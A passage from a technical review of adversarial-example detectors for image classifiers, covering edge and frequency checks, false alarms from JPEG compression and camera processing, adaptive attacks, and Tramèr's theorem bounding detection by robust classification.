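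Klingner and colleagues also note that PGD at strength 4 or below can badly mislead the network without being detected. A check that responded mainly to wrong outputs should catch those cases first. Much of the detector's success therefore probably comes from noise in the photograph, as with the edge statistics computed from the image alone. The outputs also matter somewhat, because the consistency term changes only how the network is trained, and it raised detection at strength 8 on KITTI from 70% to 97%. Better-matched maps on clean images probably allow a tighter threshold.

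Salt-and-pepper noise is an exception that fits the same explanation. At strength 8 it changes well under 1% of pixel values, though by large amounts, so most patches keep their similarity. The detector caught only 12% on KITTI. An attack confined to a small area might escape for the same reason. A suggested remedy is to run the detector on separate parts of the image.

### The claim that informed attackers cannot fool it

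Klingner and colleagues conclude that an attacker with full knowledge of the network and the detector can't fool it, which they soften to "cannot easily" in their closing section. Their main evidence is an attack that tries to keep the edges consistent while it corrupts both maps. It maximises

J_adv = J_depth + J_seg − w · J_con

where w sets how much the attacker cares about consistency. With w at 0.01 or 1, PGD was detected about as often as with no consistency term at all. On KITTI at strength 8 the detection rates were 76% and 77%, against 74% without the term.

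They suggest that fooling the network and keeping the edges consistent are conflicting goals. This may be true, but their figures don't establish it. If the goals conflicted, a heavier weight w on the consistency term should at some point lower the detection rate and weaken the attack. Raising w a hundredfold changed no detection rate by more than three percentage points on either dataset, so the term may have had too little influence. PGD keeps only the sign of the gradient, so the consistency term has no effect at any pixel where the gradient of the segmentation and depth losses outweighs the consistency gradient. They don't report a sweep up to much larger weights or a measurement of how far the attack raised the similarities, either of which would show whether the attacker faces a trade-off.

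The attack also optimised a substitute for the detector, because the real detector uses final labels and the step that picks a label has no useful gradient. Klingner and colleagues say this makes it impossible to compute a perturbation directly. Their attacker instead used the training loss, with class probabilities in place of labels and a different calculation of SSIM. Substituting a smooth function is a standard way around such a step, but its success depends on how closely the substitute follows the original, and they tried only one substitute.

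Orthogonal-PGD provides better evidence, since it had already defeated several detectors for image classifiers. The detector held up against it on Cityscapes. On KITTI, however, it missed 38% of these attacks at strength 8, compared with 29% for ordinary PGD, which seems to contradict the claim that nobody can fool it. The paper used the attack's standard settings and doesn't explain how the attack obtained gradients from a detector that has none. The tests show that these attacks had limited success, but the wider claim remains unproven.

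### Comparing a classifier that sees edges with one that doesn't

Shim and Jo (2023), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Using Edge-based Classification*, apply the idea of agreement to ordinary classification. They trained one classifier on colour photographs of 30 animal species and three more on the same photographs with an edge map added as a fourth channel. One of the three used edge maps from the Canny detector, one from the Sobel operator, and one from the Scharr operator, which is a Sobel operator with different weights. All four classifiers labelled 92% to 93% of clean images correctly.

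Each classifier gives a probability for every species. If the ordinary classifier gives species i the probability pᵢ and an edge model gives it qᵢ, the distance between them is

D = Σ |pᵢ − qᵢ|

This distance is 0 if the two agree exactly and 2 if each gives a different species a probability of 1. The detector flags the image if the largest of the three distances exceeds 1.5. For one photograph, the largest distance was 0.004 before an FGSM attack and 1.85 after the attack had changed the ordinary classifier's answer.

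Shim and Jo's follow-up, *A Study on the Efficacy of Edge-Based Adversarial Example Detection Model* (2024), repeated the FGSM test with a larger network, whose ordinary version was 96.9% accurate on clean images. The accuracies in the table are from the first version.

| ε in grey levels | Accuracy, ordinary classifier | Accuracy, edge models | Detection, 2023 | False positives, 2023 | Detection, 2024 | False positives, 2024 |
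|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 49.9% | 80–84% | 85.5% | 8.4% | 89.9% | 7.0% |
| 13 | 29.8% | 65–69% | 84.6% | 9.3% | 96.5% | 7.7% |
| 26 | 18.5% | 46–51% | 91.4% | 11.9% | 99.6% | 10.0% |
| 51 | 5.0% | 19–29% | 95.5% | 12.0% | 100% | 10.3% |
| 77 | 3.4% | 8–14% | 87.6% | 11.7% | 99.95% | 10.5% |

Only the first row is in the range that most tests on photographs use. At 51 grey levels the edge models were usually wrong too, but the detector still worked because the classifiers only have to disagree, even if all of them are wrong. It fails when they give the same wrong answer, which probably happened more often at 77 grey levels in the first version.

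Shim and Jo's false positive rates include some attacked images, because they count an attacked image as clean if the ordinary classifier still labels it correctly. At 5 grey levels, about a third of the "clean" images had been attacked. All five tests in 2023 used the same 2,021 unaltered photographs and the same threshold, so the detector must have flagged the same number of these photographs each time. At 13 grey levels it flagged 243 supposedly clean images, so at most 243 were unaltered photographs. At 77 grey levels it flagged 245, of which at most 68 could have been attacked, so at least 177 were unaltered. The false positive rate on unaltered photographs was therefore between 9% and 12%.

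Many of these false alarms occur because the first classifier mislabels a clean photograph that an edge model labels correctly, which makes the distance large. Shim and Jo expected more accurate classifiers to help, and the larger network did improve both rates.

#### Why it catches attacks that leave little noise

The follow-up also tested other attacks, at the default settings of a software package.

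| Attack | Accuracy, ordinary classifier | Accuracy, edge models | Threshold | Detection rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 17.0% | 63–76% | 1.23 | 91.1% | 9.0% |
| PGD | 0.0% | 83–89% | 1.85 | 95.2% | 4.7% |
| DeepFool | 0.5% | 92–93% | 1.35 | 92.0% | 8.4% |
| C&W | 1.6% | 91–92% | 1.36 | 91.9% | 8.1% |

Trained frequency detectors could barely tell images altered by the minimal-distortion attacks DeepFool and C&W from clean images, but this detector has a detection rate of about 92% on them. The comparison somewhat overstates this detector's advantage, because Shim and Jo used the test images to pick a separate threshold for each attack. A defender doesn't know in advance which attack will be used, and Shim and Jo list a single general threshold as future work.

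The success on minimal-distortion attacks makes sense, however, because DeepFool stops as soon as an image crosses the nearest boundary between labels, and a second classifier has its boundaries in slightly different places. A smaller perturbation is less likely to move the image across both. The edge models' accuracy on DeepFool and C&W images was within about four percentage points of their accuracy on clean photographs.

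This explanation doesn't involve edges. Shim and Jo report no attack computed against the edge models, and the results suggest that all the perturbations were computed against the ordinary classifier. Attacks often become much less effective on a network they weren't designed for, as they did on Liang and Pun's unsharpened images, where no edge maps were involved. A second ordinary classifier, trained separately on the same colour photographs, might have detected DeepFool just as well. The test lacks that control, so it provides little evidence about the value of the edge channel.

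### How well edge maps survive an attack

The edge models are supposed to help because attacks change edges less than they change textures. *Shape Defense Against Adversarial Attacks* (Borji, 2020) illustrates this with a photograph of a panda, whose Canny edge map stays almost the same under weak perturbations and changes less under PGD than under FGSM. In the medical scans that Kansana and colleagues studied, however, FGSM at about 13 grey levels added stray edge pixels, particularly around existing outlines.

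It is more informative to test whether a classifier can still use the edges. Borji trained a classifier on the Canny maps of clean images, then tested it on new Canny maps made from attacked images. On handwritten digits, FGSM at 32/255 lowered accuracy only from 96.4% to 95.1%. On CIFAR-10, accuracy fell from 49.0% to 25.8% at 8/255. It was still 25.8% at 32/255, even though four times as much noise should have lowered it further. Part of the drop may therefore come from some difference in how the new edge maps were made.

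Digits have bold outlines on a plain background, so their edges are much stronger than the noise. Outlines in small photographs are often faint, and a perturbation can push a weak edge below Canny's threshold or raise some texture above it. This difference between strong and weak edges also explains how the two kinds of agreement check can make apparently opposite assumptions. The road-scene detector uses graded edges, which pick up faint noise. Shim and Jo's edge models depend on strong edges surviving, and Shim and Jo raised the thresholds of their edge detectors to make noise less likely to register.

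### What happens when the attack targets the edges

An attack aimed at the edge map is much harder to survive than one aimed at something else. In *Can Shape Structure Features Improve Model Robustness under Diverse Adversarial Settings?*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2021) trained classifiers on edge maps alone and attacked the whole chain, from pixels to edges to label. Canny's thresholds, like the choice of a label in the road-scene detector, have no useful gradient, so they approximated the thresholding steps with smooth functions that let the attacker compute a gradient through the edge detector.

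One study compared three kinds of edges on Fashion MNIST's clothing images, at an ε of 25/255. RCF is a neural network that detects edges, and such networks are known to be vulnerable to adversarial attacks themselves.

| Edges | Clean accuracy | FGSM | PGD, 10 steps | PGD, 40 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RCF | 90.2% | 50.1% | 3.4% | 0.2% |
| Canny | 88.3% | 67.0% | 54.1% | 40.0% |
| Robust Canny | 87.0% | 79.0% | 78.5% | 76.8% |

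An ordinary classifier scored 0.5% under the 40-step attack, so learned edges gave no protection and plain Canny edges gave some. Robust Canny, the paper's own modification, sets every weak gradient to zero before it traces the edges. It works best with a wider blur and higher thresholds. All three changes remove noise but also some real detail.

The results matter for both kinds of agreement check. They show that an attacker can get past a step without a gradient, which weakens one of the arguments for the road-scene detector. Accuracy can also keep falling as the attack takes more steps, as it did from 67% to 40% for plain Canny, so testing with a weak attack can make an edge model look much safer than it is.

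Shim and Jo's detector may be easier to attack than any of the models in the table. Its edge models also receive the three colour channels, so a perturbation could mislead them through the colours without changing any edges. To escape detection, an attacker would have to bring the ordinary classifier and all three edge models close to the same wrong answer, and could do this by including all four networks in one loss.

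A defender could remove the colour channels as a route for attack by comparing the ordinary classifier with one that takes only Robust Canny edges as input, but the edge classifier is less accurate on clean images. On CIFAR-10, Sun and colleagues report 91.9% accuracy for the ordinary classifier and 67.9% for the edge classifier. The two must therefore give different labels to at least 24% of clean images, and a detector that treated every disagreement as an attack would flag all of them. On Fashion MNIST, where outlines are clear, the same calculation gives a minimum of about 6%.

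## Tests on benign images that look attacked

Disagreement between two classifiers is one cause of false alarms. Detectors that measure pixel noise can also raise them because cameras and editing software, like attacks, change fine detail. A grainy or heavily sharpened photograph can have as much gradient energy as an attacked one.

### What cameras and editing do to fine detail

Sensor noise is the closest benign match to the noise model of an attack. At the moment of capture, the noise in each pixel is independent of the noise in its neighbours. Noise with standard deviation σ adds 4σ² per pixel to the gradient energy, the same amount as FGSM with ε = σ under the noise model. A standard deviation of 4 grey levels, which is plausible in dim light, therefore adds as much as an attack at 4/255.

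Few photographs keep this noise in its raw form. In *Tackle CSM in JPEG Steganalysis with Data Adaptation* (2026), Abecidan, Itier and colleagues compared two versions of one photograph. Denoising made the noise in neighbouring pixels positively correlated, and sharpening made it negatively correlated. By the formula 4σ²(1 − ρ), positive correlation lowers gradient energy and negative correlation raises it, though denoising and sharpening also change σ. The table shows the effect of two of their 3 × 3 filters on raw noise of 2 grey levels, calculated rather than measured.

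| Processing | σ afterwards | Correlation ρ | Energy added per pixel | ε that adds as much |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.0 | 0 | 16 | 2/255 |
| Denoising | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.75 | 0.4/255 |
| Sharpening | 4.1 | −0.24 | 84 | 4.6/255 |

The same raw noise contributes 112 times as much energy after sharpening as after denoising. This sharpening filter also strengthens the picture itself. It multiplies the gradient energy of a clean step between two flat areas by about 2.4 and doubles the magnitude of the highest-frequency horizontal and vertical patterns.

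Fine texture, such as gravel or woven cloth, raises both measures even without noise, because neighbouring pixels differ. The texture's power usually still falls with frequency, while the power of independent noise doesn't, so a detector that compares power across frequencies is more likely to tell them apart than one that uses total energy.

Enlarging a photograph makes neighbouring pixels more alike, so both measures fall. Shrinking it can raise or lower them. If software halves the width and height by averaging 2 × 2 blocks, independent noise loses three quarters of its energy per pixel, but a gentle slope in brightness becomes twice as steep, which quadruples the squared differences between neighbouring pixels.

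JPEG compression can also raise or lower the measures. It divides the image into blocks of 8 × 8 pixels, breaks each block into wave patterns, and rounds the strength of each pattern to a multiple of a step size, which is larger for finer patterns. At quality 50, on the usual scale of 1 to 100, the standard step for the finest brightness pattern is 99, so any strength below about 50 becomes zero. Independent noise of 8 grey levels gives that pattern a typical strength of 8, so compression almost always removes the noise from that pattern.

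JPEG rounds each 8×8-pixel block separately, so neighbouring blocks may no longer meet smoothly. In a patch of sky that brightens by one grey level per pixel from left to right, every horizontal difference between neighbouring pixels is 1, so the gradient energy (the average squared difference) is also 1. If compression flattens each block to its average, each row has seven differences of 0 and then a jump of 8, which gives a gradient energy of 64/8 = 8. The energy has risen eightfold even though JPEG removed detail. The jumps repeat every 8 pixels, which adds peaks to the spectrum at 28, 56, 84 and 112 cycles per image width in a photograph 224 pixels wide. JPEG flattens a slope this steep only at quality settings below about 15, but it flattens gentler slopes at higher settings.

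### JPEG copies that resembled attacks

Kim, Kim and Woo (2026), in *Adversarial Deepfake Generation and an Investigation of Purification-Based Adversarial Detection*, describe a detector that failed because of JPEG. They generated 1,002 fake faces and attacked them with PGD at ε = 2/255 to make 12 deepfake classifiers label them as real. The attack simulated JPEG compression at every step so that the perturbations would survive it.

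Kim and colleagues noticed that cropping an attacked image weakened the attack by different amounts on different classifiers, and tried to use this to detect attacks. They made three crops of each image, ran them through eight deepfake classifiers, and recorded how far each output moved from its value for the whole image, which gave 24 numbers per image. The best single number had an AUC of 76.1%, but a random forest that used all 24 reached 98.1%. It flagged fewer than 0.5% of the unattacked fakes as attacked.

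They then altered 20 real images in various ways and used cosine similarity to compare the resulting 24 numbers with the pattern for suspected attacks. Cosine similarity is 1 if two lists of numbers are proportional and 0 if they are unrelated.

| Change to a real image | Cosine similarity to the attack pattern |
|---|---|
| JPEG, quality 70 | 0.964 |
| JPEG, quality 80 | 0.952 |
| JPEG, quality 50 | 0.921 |
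| Gaussian noise, 5 grey levels | 0.890 |
| Rotation by 20° | 0.826 |
| Rotation by 15° | 0.817 |
| Light blur | 0.765 |
| Gaussian noise, 13 grey levels | 0.682 |
| Stronger blur | 0.674 |
| Poisson noise | 0.642 |

Kim and colleagues overstate their result when they call the JPEG copies indistinguishable from attacks, because cosine similarity ignores the size of the changes. In another of their tests, a random forest separated 400 attacked images from 400 JPEG copies of real images with an AUC of 95.2%.

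The detector still failed on images from a public competition. Kim and colleagues estimated each image's JPEG quality from its block edges and found that false positives rose steeply as quality fell.

| Estimated JPEG quality | Images | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Below 50 | 556 | 87.2% |
| 50–59 | 618 | 71.7% |
| 60–69 | 469 | 43.1% |
| 70–79 | 823 | 23.0% |
| 80–89 | 1,091 | 10.5% |
| 90 and above | 2,445 | 6.7% |

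These groups contain 6,002 of the competition's 24,404 images, and the false positive rate across them is about 27%. Because the quality is estimated, some images may be in the wrong group.

The signal came entirely from the outputs of deepfake classifiers, not from edge statistics, so the 87% does not directly measure how often an edge detector would produce false positives. But the first test had used unattacked fakes as its clean images, and its very low false positive rate did not predict the result on compressed photographs. An edge detector tested only on uncompressed images could have the same weakness.

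Kim and colleagues also tried a signal that depends more directly on fine detail. They smoothed each image with a 3 × 3 median filter, which replaces every pixel with the middle value of its neighbourhood, and measured how much a deepfake classifier's output changed. The AUC for detecting their own attacks was 98.2%, but it fell to 78.9% after JPEG compression at quality 80. For attacked face-swap images, it was 85% at quality 95, 69% at quality 80 and 47% at quality 70, which is no better than guessing. Compression had apparently erased the fine perturbation that the filter was meant to remove.

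### Cover-source mismatch

Researchers in steganalysis have long called this kind of failure cover-source mismatch. It occurs when a detector's training images come from a different source than the images it later classifies. A cover is an image before anyone hides a message in it, and its source is the camera, the settings and all the processing that produced the file.

Mallet, Beneš and Cogranne (2024), in *Cover-source mismatch in steganalysis*, explain how images from an unfamiliar source can cause very high false positive rates. Hiding a message shifts an image's statistics only slightly, while a new camera or editing program can shift them much further, sometimes into the range that the detector has learned to treat as altered. In the studies they reviewed, JPEG compression had the largest effect.

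Giboulot, Bas and colleagues measured the effect with a modern neural network in *The Cover Source Mismatch Problem in Deep-Learning Steganalysis*. Their error is the average of the false positive rate and the share of hidden messages missed, so guessing gives 50%. A network trained on photographs from a Nikon D610 had an error of 1.6% on other photographs from that camera and 44.3% on photographs from a Canon EOS 500D. The Canon photographs were harder in any case because they were taken at a much higher light sensitivity, but a network trained on them had an error of only 16.8%. Changing the processing had an even larger effect, raising the error by as much as 49 percentage points with the same camera, settings and scenes.

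Changing a single processing setting can be enough to cause false positives. For *Using Set Covering to Generate Databases for Holistic Steganalysis* (2022), Abecidan, Itier and colleagues trained a simpler detector on images without denoising. Its error was 5% on similar images and 77% on images with maximum denoising. If half of the test images held hidden messages, missing every message would account for only 50 of the 77 points, so the false positive rate must have been at least 54%.

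Liu and colleagues' detectors for adversarial perturbations use feature sets from steganalysis, so they probably share this weakness. How much it affects them would depend on the strength of the attack. Hidden messages usually leave a fainter trace than an attack at 8/255, so the detectors may still work fairly well on strong attacks when the camera changes. Detecting an attack at 1/255 or 2/255 is much more like detecting a hidden message.

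### How often edge and frequency detectors misfire

*Training Ensembles to Detect Adversarial Examples* (2017) used the false positive rate on harmless random noise as its main measure, but such figures are scarce for edge and frequency detectors. Most published tests use clean images from the same dataset as the training images. Even then, the image-only frequency detector flagged 29% of clean ImageNet photographs in the AutoAttack test at 8/255. The road-scene detector is an exception among the edge-based methods because it was also tested on Gaussian noise. It flagged the noise almost as often as it flagged FGSM.

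The closest recent figure comes from *Provable Adversarial Detection* (2026), whose detector is built on a different idea. It reports 96.4% accuracy in a test with Gaussian noise. The detector's precision and detection rate imply a false positive rate of about 3% if half of the test images were attacked. The paper concludes that its detector doesn't mistake natural corruptions such as blur, snow, fog and JPEG compression for attacks, but it gives results only for noise. The cosine similarities in the deepfake study suggest that good results on noise may not carry over to compression.

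Producing the missing figures would take little work. A tester would set a detector's threshold on clean photographs, then run the detector on the same photographs after sharpening, resizing and JPEG compression at several qualities.

### What calibration can repair

The simplest fix is to set a separate threshold for each image source. *Feature Squeezing* (2017) sets its threshold so that at most 5% of legitimate images exceed it, and a defender could do the same for each camera.

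Suppose the scores of clean images from camera A follow a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The scores of clean images from camera B, which is noisier, have an average of 2 and the same standard deviation. Suppose also that an attack adds 3 to the score of an image from either camera.

| Threshold | A: false positives | A: attacks caught | B: false positives | B: attacks caught |
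|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set on A alone | 5% | 91% | 64% | over 99% |
| Set for 5% over both cameras | 0.05% | 39% | 10% | 96% |
| Set on B alone | 0.01% | 26% | 5% | 91% |
| Separate for each camera | 5% | 91% | 5% | 91% |

A single threshold strict enough for the noisy camera misses three quarters of attacks on the clean one. Separate thresholds avoid this only because the example assumes that scores vary equally on both cameras. If scores on camera B varied twice as much, its own 5% threshold would catch only 44% of attacks.

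Separate thresholds also require the defender to know where each image came from. The defender can try to infer the source from the image, but Mallet and colleagues point out that mistakes in this step add to the detector's errors, and that nobody can prepare for every possible source.

The mix of images used for calibration matters too. In the deepfake competition, Kim and colleagues added a rule to their system for spotting fake faces because, on their calibration images, it caught 825 more fakes and raised only 392 more false alarms. But that set held 5,000 fakes and 2,000 real images, so the rule caught an additional 16.5% of the fakes and wrongly flagged an additional 19.6% of the real images. In the competition itself, the system labelled only 43% to 57% of real images correctly.

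In other cases, changing the threshold does not help. On Canon photographs, the network's scores barely separated altered images from clean ones. Giboulot and colleagues calculated each error at the best threshold for the test images, so recalibration could not lower the 44.3% error on these photographs.

A defender can instead train on a wider range of benign images. Giboulot and colleagues trained on an equal mix of images from all five cameras in their study, without increasing the total number of images. The error on each camera was only 0.9 to 3.6 percentage points higher than when they trained on that camera alone, though for the Nikon it still rose from 1.6% to 2.5%.

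That mix included every camera in the test, which a defender can't count on. Abecidan and colleagues (2026) tested detectors on photographs from three Flickr users whose editing habits they didn't know. Detectors trained on a mix of eight representative sources had an error 7 to 36 points higher than detectors trained on the right source. The researchers then used 500 unlabelled photographs from each user to learn a filter that imitated the user's processing, and trained on images passed through it. This reduced the gap to between 6 and 9 points for two users, but it was still 24 to 27 points for the third.

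Neither method can recover a trace that compression has destroyed. If the scores in the median-filter test followed bell curves of equal width, a threshold with a 5% false positive rate would catch about 91% of attacks before compression at quality 80. Recalibrating the threshold on compressed images would keep the false positive rate at 5%, but the detector would catch only about 30% of attacks.

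## Limits on detection when the attacker knows the detector

Most of the detection rates so far were measured on attacks designed to fool only the classifier. An adaptive attack is designed with knowledge of both the classifier and the detector. It is a much harder test, especially for a detector that measures one fixed property of the pixels.

### Why a fixed statistic is a weak barrier

An attacker can change any of the 150,528 values in a 224 × 224 colour image. Holding the gradient energy at its original level imposes one condition on those changes, which leaves 150,527 independent ways to vary the perturbation. Adding features to the detector doesn't help much, because a detector usually combines them into one score. SpectralDefense, for example, adds up 3,072 weighted magnitudes, and the attacker only has to keep the total low.

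This count doesn't prove that evasion is easy, since the perturbation must change the network's output while leaving the score unchanged. But many such perturbations seem to exist. The low-frequency attacks on vision-language models described earlier, for example, usually succeeded. According to Doshisha University's *Stress-Testing AI Vision Systems* (2026), Yoshida and Okuda showed in December 2025 that perturbations can match an image's spectrum and still fool a wide range of networks.

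Corbino concedes that an attacker who knows the gradient-energy statistic T could hold it near its clean value, but expects that doing so would lower the attack's success rate or require a larger ε. The paper doesn't measure either effect. It does cite PGD as a mild indication of what such an attacker could do, because PGD raised T much less than FGSM did and yet left the classifier almost certain of the wrong label. The attacker may well be able to accept this tradeoff. AutoAttack almost never failed on ImageNet even at 1/255, so an attacker who can use 8/255 has a much larger ε than is needed to fool the classifier.

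### The record since 2017

Carlini and Wagner surveyed ten detectors in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017) and concluded that the properties researchers had believed intrinsic to adversarial images were not. Many of the detectors failed even when the attacker didn't know which defence was in use. Tramèr's *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (2021) reports that later tests completely broke many other published detectors, many of which were simple statistical tests on a network's internal features.

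*Learning to Verify* (Vashagh and Razavi-Far, 2026) tested four common kinds of network-reading detector against attacks at 8/255 that targeted each detector directly. The table shows the share of successful attacks that each detector missed. SVHN contains photographs of house numbers, and STL-10 contains photographs in ten classes.

| What the detector measures | CIFAR-10 | SVHN | STL-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
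| The network's confidence in its label | 99.4% | 97.2% | 99.9% |
| "Energy", a score from all of the network's raw outputs | 99.3% | 97.0% | 99.9% |
| Distance from the typical features of a class | 100% | 97.0% | 99.7% |
| Internal activations, with logistic regression | 98.0% | 98.6% | 100% |

The AUCs were between 0.6% and 37%, well below the 50% expected from guessing, so the detector usually scored attacked images as more normal than clean ones. Reversing the score would help only briefly, because an informed attacker could aim for an ordinary score instead of an extremely low one.

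None of these four detectors measures edges or frequencies, and there are few informed attacks on detectors that do. Klingner and colleagues attacked their own road-scene detector with limited success, but their attacks may have been weak. Until there are better tests, we can use a theorem by Tramèr to judge whether a claimed detection rate is plausible.

### Tramèr's theorem

A detector doesn't have to work out the correct label, but Tramèr proves that this makes detecting an attack easier than undoing it by at most a factor of two in distance, if computing time is unlimited.

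The theorem treats the detector and the classifier as one system, which either labels an image or rejects it. The system is robust on an image at distance ε if it meets two conditions:

- It labels the original image correctly. Rejecting it counts as an error.
- It either rejects or correctly labels every altered version within distance ε.

Suppose a system is robust at distance ε on 90% of images. Tramèr uses it to build a classifier that never rejects anything and is robust at distance ε/2 on at least 90% of images. The classifier works as follows:

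1. It runs the system on the image it receives. If the system gives a label, the classifier returns that label.
2. If the system rejects the image, the classifier searches all images within ε/2 of it for one that the system accepts, and returns the label of that image.
3. If there is no such image, it guesses.

Suppose the system is robust on an original image, and an attacked copy is at most ε/2 away. The search around the copy will find an accepted image, because the original is within range and the system accepts it. The search may find a different image first, but that image is also at most ε/2 from the copy, so it is within ε of the original. The system gives only correct labels within that distance, so the label of the image it finds is correct.

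A toy example with single-pixel images shows where the factor of two comes from. Suppose the only cat has a grey level of 100, the only dog has 109, and the system accepts those two values and rejects everything else. It is robust at a distance of 8 levels, because turning one animal into the other takes a change of 9. If an attacker moves the cat to 104, the classifier searches from 100 to 108 and finds only the cat. If the attacker moves it to 105, the classifier searches from 101 to 109 and finds only the dog. The classifier can therefore correct changes of up to 4 levels, half the distance at which the system can detect them.

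Similarly, an error-correcting code that can detect a given number of errors can correct half as many. The proof applies to any distance measure that obeys the triangle inequality (a detour is never shorter than the direct route), including L∞, L2 and L0.

### What the theorem implies for published claims

The theorem lets a reader compare a detector with the best robust classifier at half the distance. Most papers report detection rates, so Tramèr first converts them:

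robust accuracy ≥ 1 − (share of attacks missed + false positive rate + classifier's error on clean images)

One CIFAR-10 detector missed at most 19% of attacks at an L2 distance of 4 and had a false positive rate of at most 20%. Its classifier mislabelled 5% of clean images. If these rates held for every attack, the system would have a robust accuracy of at least 56%. The theorem would then give a classifier with the same robust accuracy at an L2 distance of 2, where the best classifier Tramèr knew of reached 10%.

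Tramèr did this for 14 published detectors, and 12 of them, including *Feature Squeezing*, implied a classifier better than the best one available. Each row below gives a different claim, and distances are L∞ unless marked otherwise.

| Dataset | Distance ε | Robust accuracy implied by the detector's results | Robust classifier at ε/2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.5 | at least 98% | 94% |
| CIFAR-10 | 4/255 | at least 96% | 85% |
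| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | at least 66% | 79% |
| CIFAR-10 | 20/255 | at least 81% | 59% |
| CIFAR-10 | 2.9 (L2) | at least 75% | 30% |
| ImageNet | 2/255 | at least 68% | 55% |
| ImageNet | 10/255 | at least 76% | 30% |

These detectors' results much more likely fail to hold for all attacks than reflect an unnoticed breakthrough in robust classification, because most of the detectors had been tested only against fixed attacks. The classifiers in the last column date from 2022 or earlier, and better ones would narrow the gaps.

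The same calculation applies to the frequency detectors. On CIFAR-10, Lorenz and colleagues' image-only detector caught 100% of AutoAttack images at 8/255 and flagged about 4% of clean ones. If the classifier mislabels 5% of clean images, the implied robust accuracy with the detector is 91% at 8/255. A detector that did this well against every attack would yield a classifier with 91% robust accuracy at 4/255, while the best classifier in Tramèr's comparison reaches 79%. This gap is a strong reason to expect the detection rate to fall against an attacker who knows the detector.

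### What the theorem leaves open

The classifier in the proof is too slow to be practical. For a 32 × 32 colour image, searching within 4/255 means trying up to nine options for each of 3,072 values, or about 10^2931 images. A better search could skip most of them, but Tramèr considers the search intractable when the detector is a neural network. A fast, robust detector could therefore exist even if no fast classifier is equally robust at half the distance.

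Tramèr still finds such a detector implausible, because nobody knows how to use extra computing time to make a classifier more robust. Robustness seems to be limited by the amount of training data. On CIFAR-10, adversarial training can reach 100% robust accuracy on the training images but does much worse on new ones. The slow classifier needs no more training data than the detector it is built from, so its robustness would be just as surprising. This argument rests on current experience, and a new technique could overturn it.

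Tramèr also proves a converse, that a classifier robust at ε/2 can be turned into a slow detector robust at ε. The detector rejects any image that has a differently labelled image within ε/2. Systems with mathematically proven robustness closely fit this factor of two. On CIFAR-10, one such classifier has a robust accuracy of 39% at 4/255, and one such detector reaches 37% at 8/255. When both distances double, the figures are 33% and 32%.

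The theorem doesn't address attackers who don't know the detector. A system fails Tramèr's definition if a single image within ε gets a wrong label, even if no attacker would find that image. The detector may still catch someone who runs a standard attack without considering it, and detection rates on fixed attacks help estimate how often. The theorem also doesn't cover attacks that paste a visible patch onto an image, because the usual measure of a patch's size doesn't satisfy the triangle inequality.

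### A detector trained against informed attackers

Vashagh and Razavi-Far trained a detector on informed attacks to try to make it withstand them. They left the classifier unchanged and trained a copy of it, called the verifier, to recover the original label from images perturbed to fool both networks. In use, the detector flags an image if the verifier gives too low a probability to the label the classifier picked.

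All the training attacks were PGD at 8/255. The table shows detection rates at a false positive rate of 5%, against attackers who knew both networks.

| Attack | CIFAR-10 | SVHN | STL-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, 8/255 | 38.8% | 41.7% | 46.9% |
| Attack based on AutoAttack, 8/255 | 39.0% | 43.0% | 46.9% |
| C&W-style attack, L2 distance up to 3 | 2.7% | 2.4% | 62.0% |

This is far better than the four detectors tested earlier, but more than half of the attacks at 8/255 still go undetected. At a false positive rate of 1%, the detection rate is only 22% to 29%. Training on informed attacks is essential. When Vashagh and Razavi-Far removed them, the AUC for PGD on CIFAR-10 fell from 82% to 1%.

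The verifier depends on the attacker staying within the limit used in training. The results for the C&W-style attack vary widely, probably because of image size. In a 32 × 32 image, the training limit of 8/255 allows an L2 distance of at most 1.74, so an attack allowed a distance of 3 can make much larger perturbations than any in the verifier's training data. STL-10 photographs are normally 96 × 96, where 8/255 allows about 5.2. An L2 limit of 3 is comparatively strict for these images, and the verifier catches most of the attacks.

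These results don't conflict with the theorem. On CIFAR-10, the classifier mislabels about 7% of clean images, the detector flags 5.6% of them, and about 57% of PGD attacks get past the detector at the thresholds used in deployment. By Tramèr's conversion, robust accuracy against this attack is at least 30% at 8/255 and can't be much above 40%. That implies a classifier far weaker than those already available at 4/255.

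In Tramèr's comparison, an adversarially trained classifier with no detector labelled 59% of attacked CIFAR-10 images correctly at 10/255. The verifier's main advantage is that adding it to an existing classifier doesn't require retraining.

### A claimed guarantee

*Provable Adversarial Detection* makes the bolder claim that attacks inevitably leave a detectable trace. Its detector compares the network's internal features for each image with a copy of the image in which every pixel value is rounded to a neighbouring prime number. A secret bit for each value determines whether it is rounded up or down. An attack is expected to shift the features much more than the rounded image, creating a mismatch between the two.

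On CIFAR-10, the detector was more than 95% accurate on 12 of 13 fixed attacks, and 85.7% accurate on the other, a Gaussian blur. Against attackers who knew everything except the secret bits, it was 84% to 90% accurate on three datasets of small images.

The paper's guarantee doesn't seem to follow from its assumptions. The paper says the gap between clean and attacked images grows at least in proportion to dσ²ε², where d is the number of pixel values and σ describes how strongly the features react to a change. This would require a minimum shift in the features, but the relevant assumption is only that their average squared shift is *at most* dσ²ε². Features that barely move would satisfy it and leave little or no gap. A more explicit bound in the appendix shrinks as ε grows and can reach zero. The paper acknowledges that its guarantees depend on its assumptions and hold only locally.

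The theorem also casts doubt on the results for fixed attacks. In the AutoAttack test, the system correctly labelled or blocked 94.9% of images. If half of them were attacked, the robust accuracy is at least about 90%. The listed attack strengths are 4/255 and 8/255, so the implied classifier would have 90% robust accuracy at 2/255 or 4/255, against 85% and 79% in Tramèr's comparison. The results for informed attackers do not imply such high robust accuracy. With a classifier that mislabels 5% of clean images, even 90% detection accuracy gives a minimum robust accuracy of only about 75%.

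The theorem still applies when the bits are secret, because it covers every image within ε, whether or not an attacker can find it. Secrecy can only make the harmful images harder to find, and it may not do so here. Before rounding, the detector scales pixel values to whole numbers up to 10^k, and its average accuracy stayed between about 95.4% and 95.7% for every k from 3 to 8. At k = 8, neighbouring primes are at most 220 apart, so rounding to a prime changes a pixel by less than a thousandth of a grey level, whatever the secret bits are. The rounded image is then practically the same as the original, so not knowing the bits hinders an attacker very little.

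## Head-to-head comparisons with other kinds of detector

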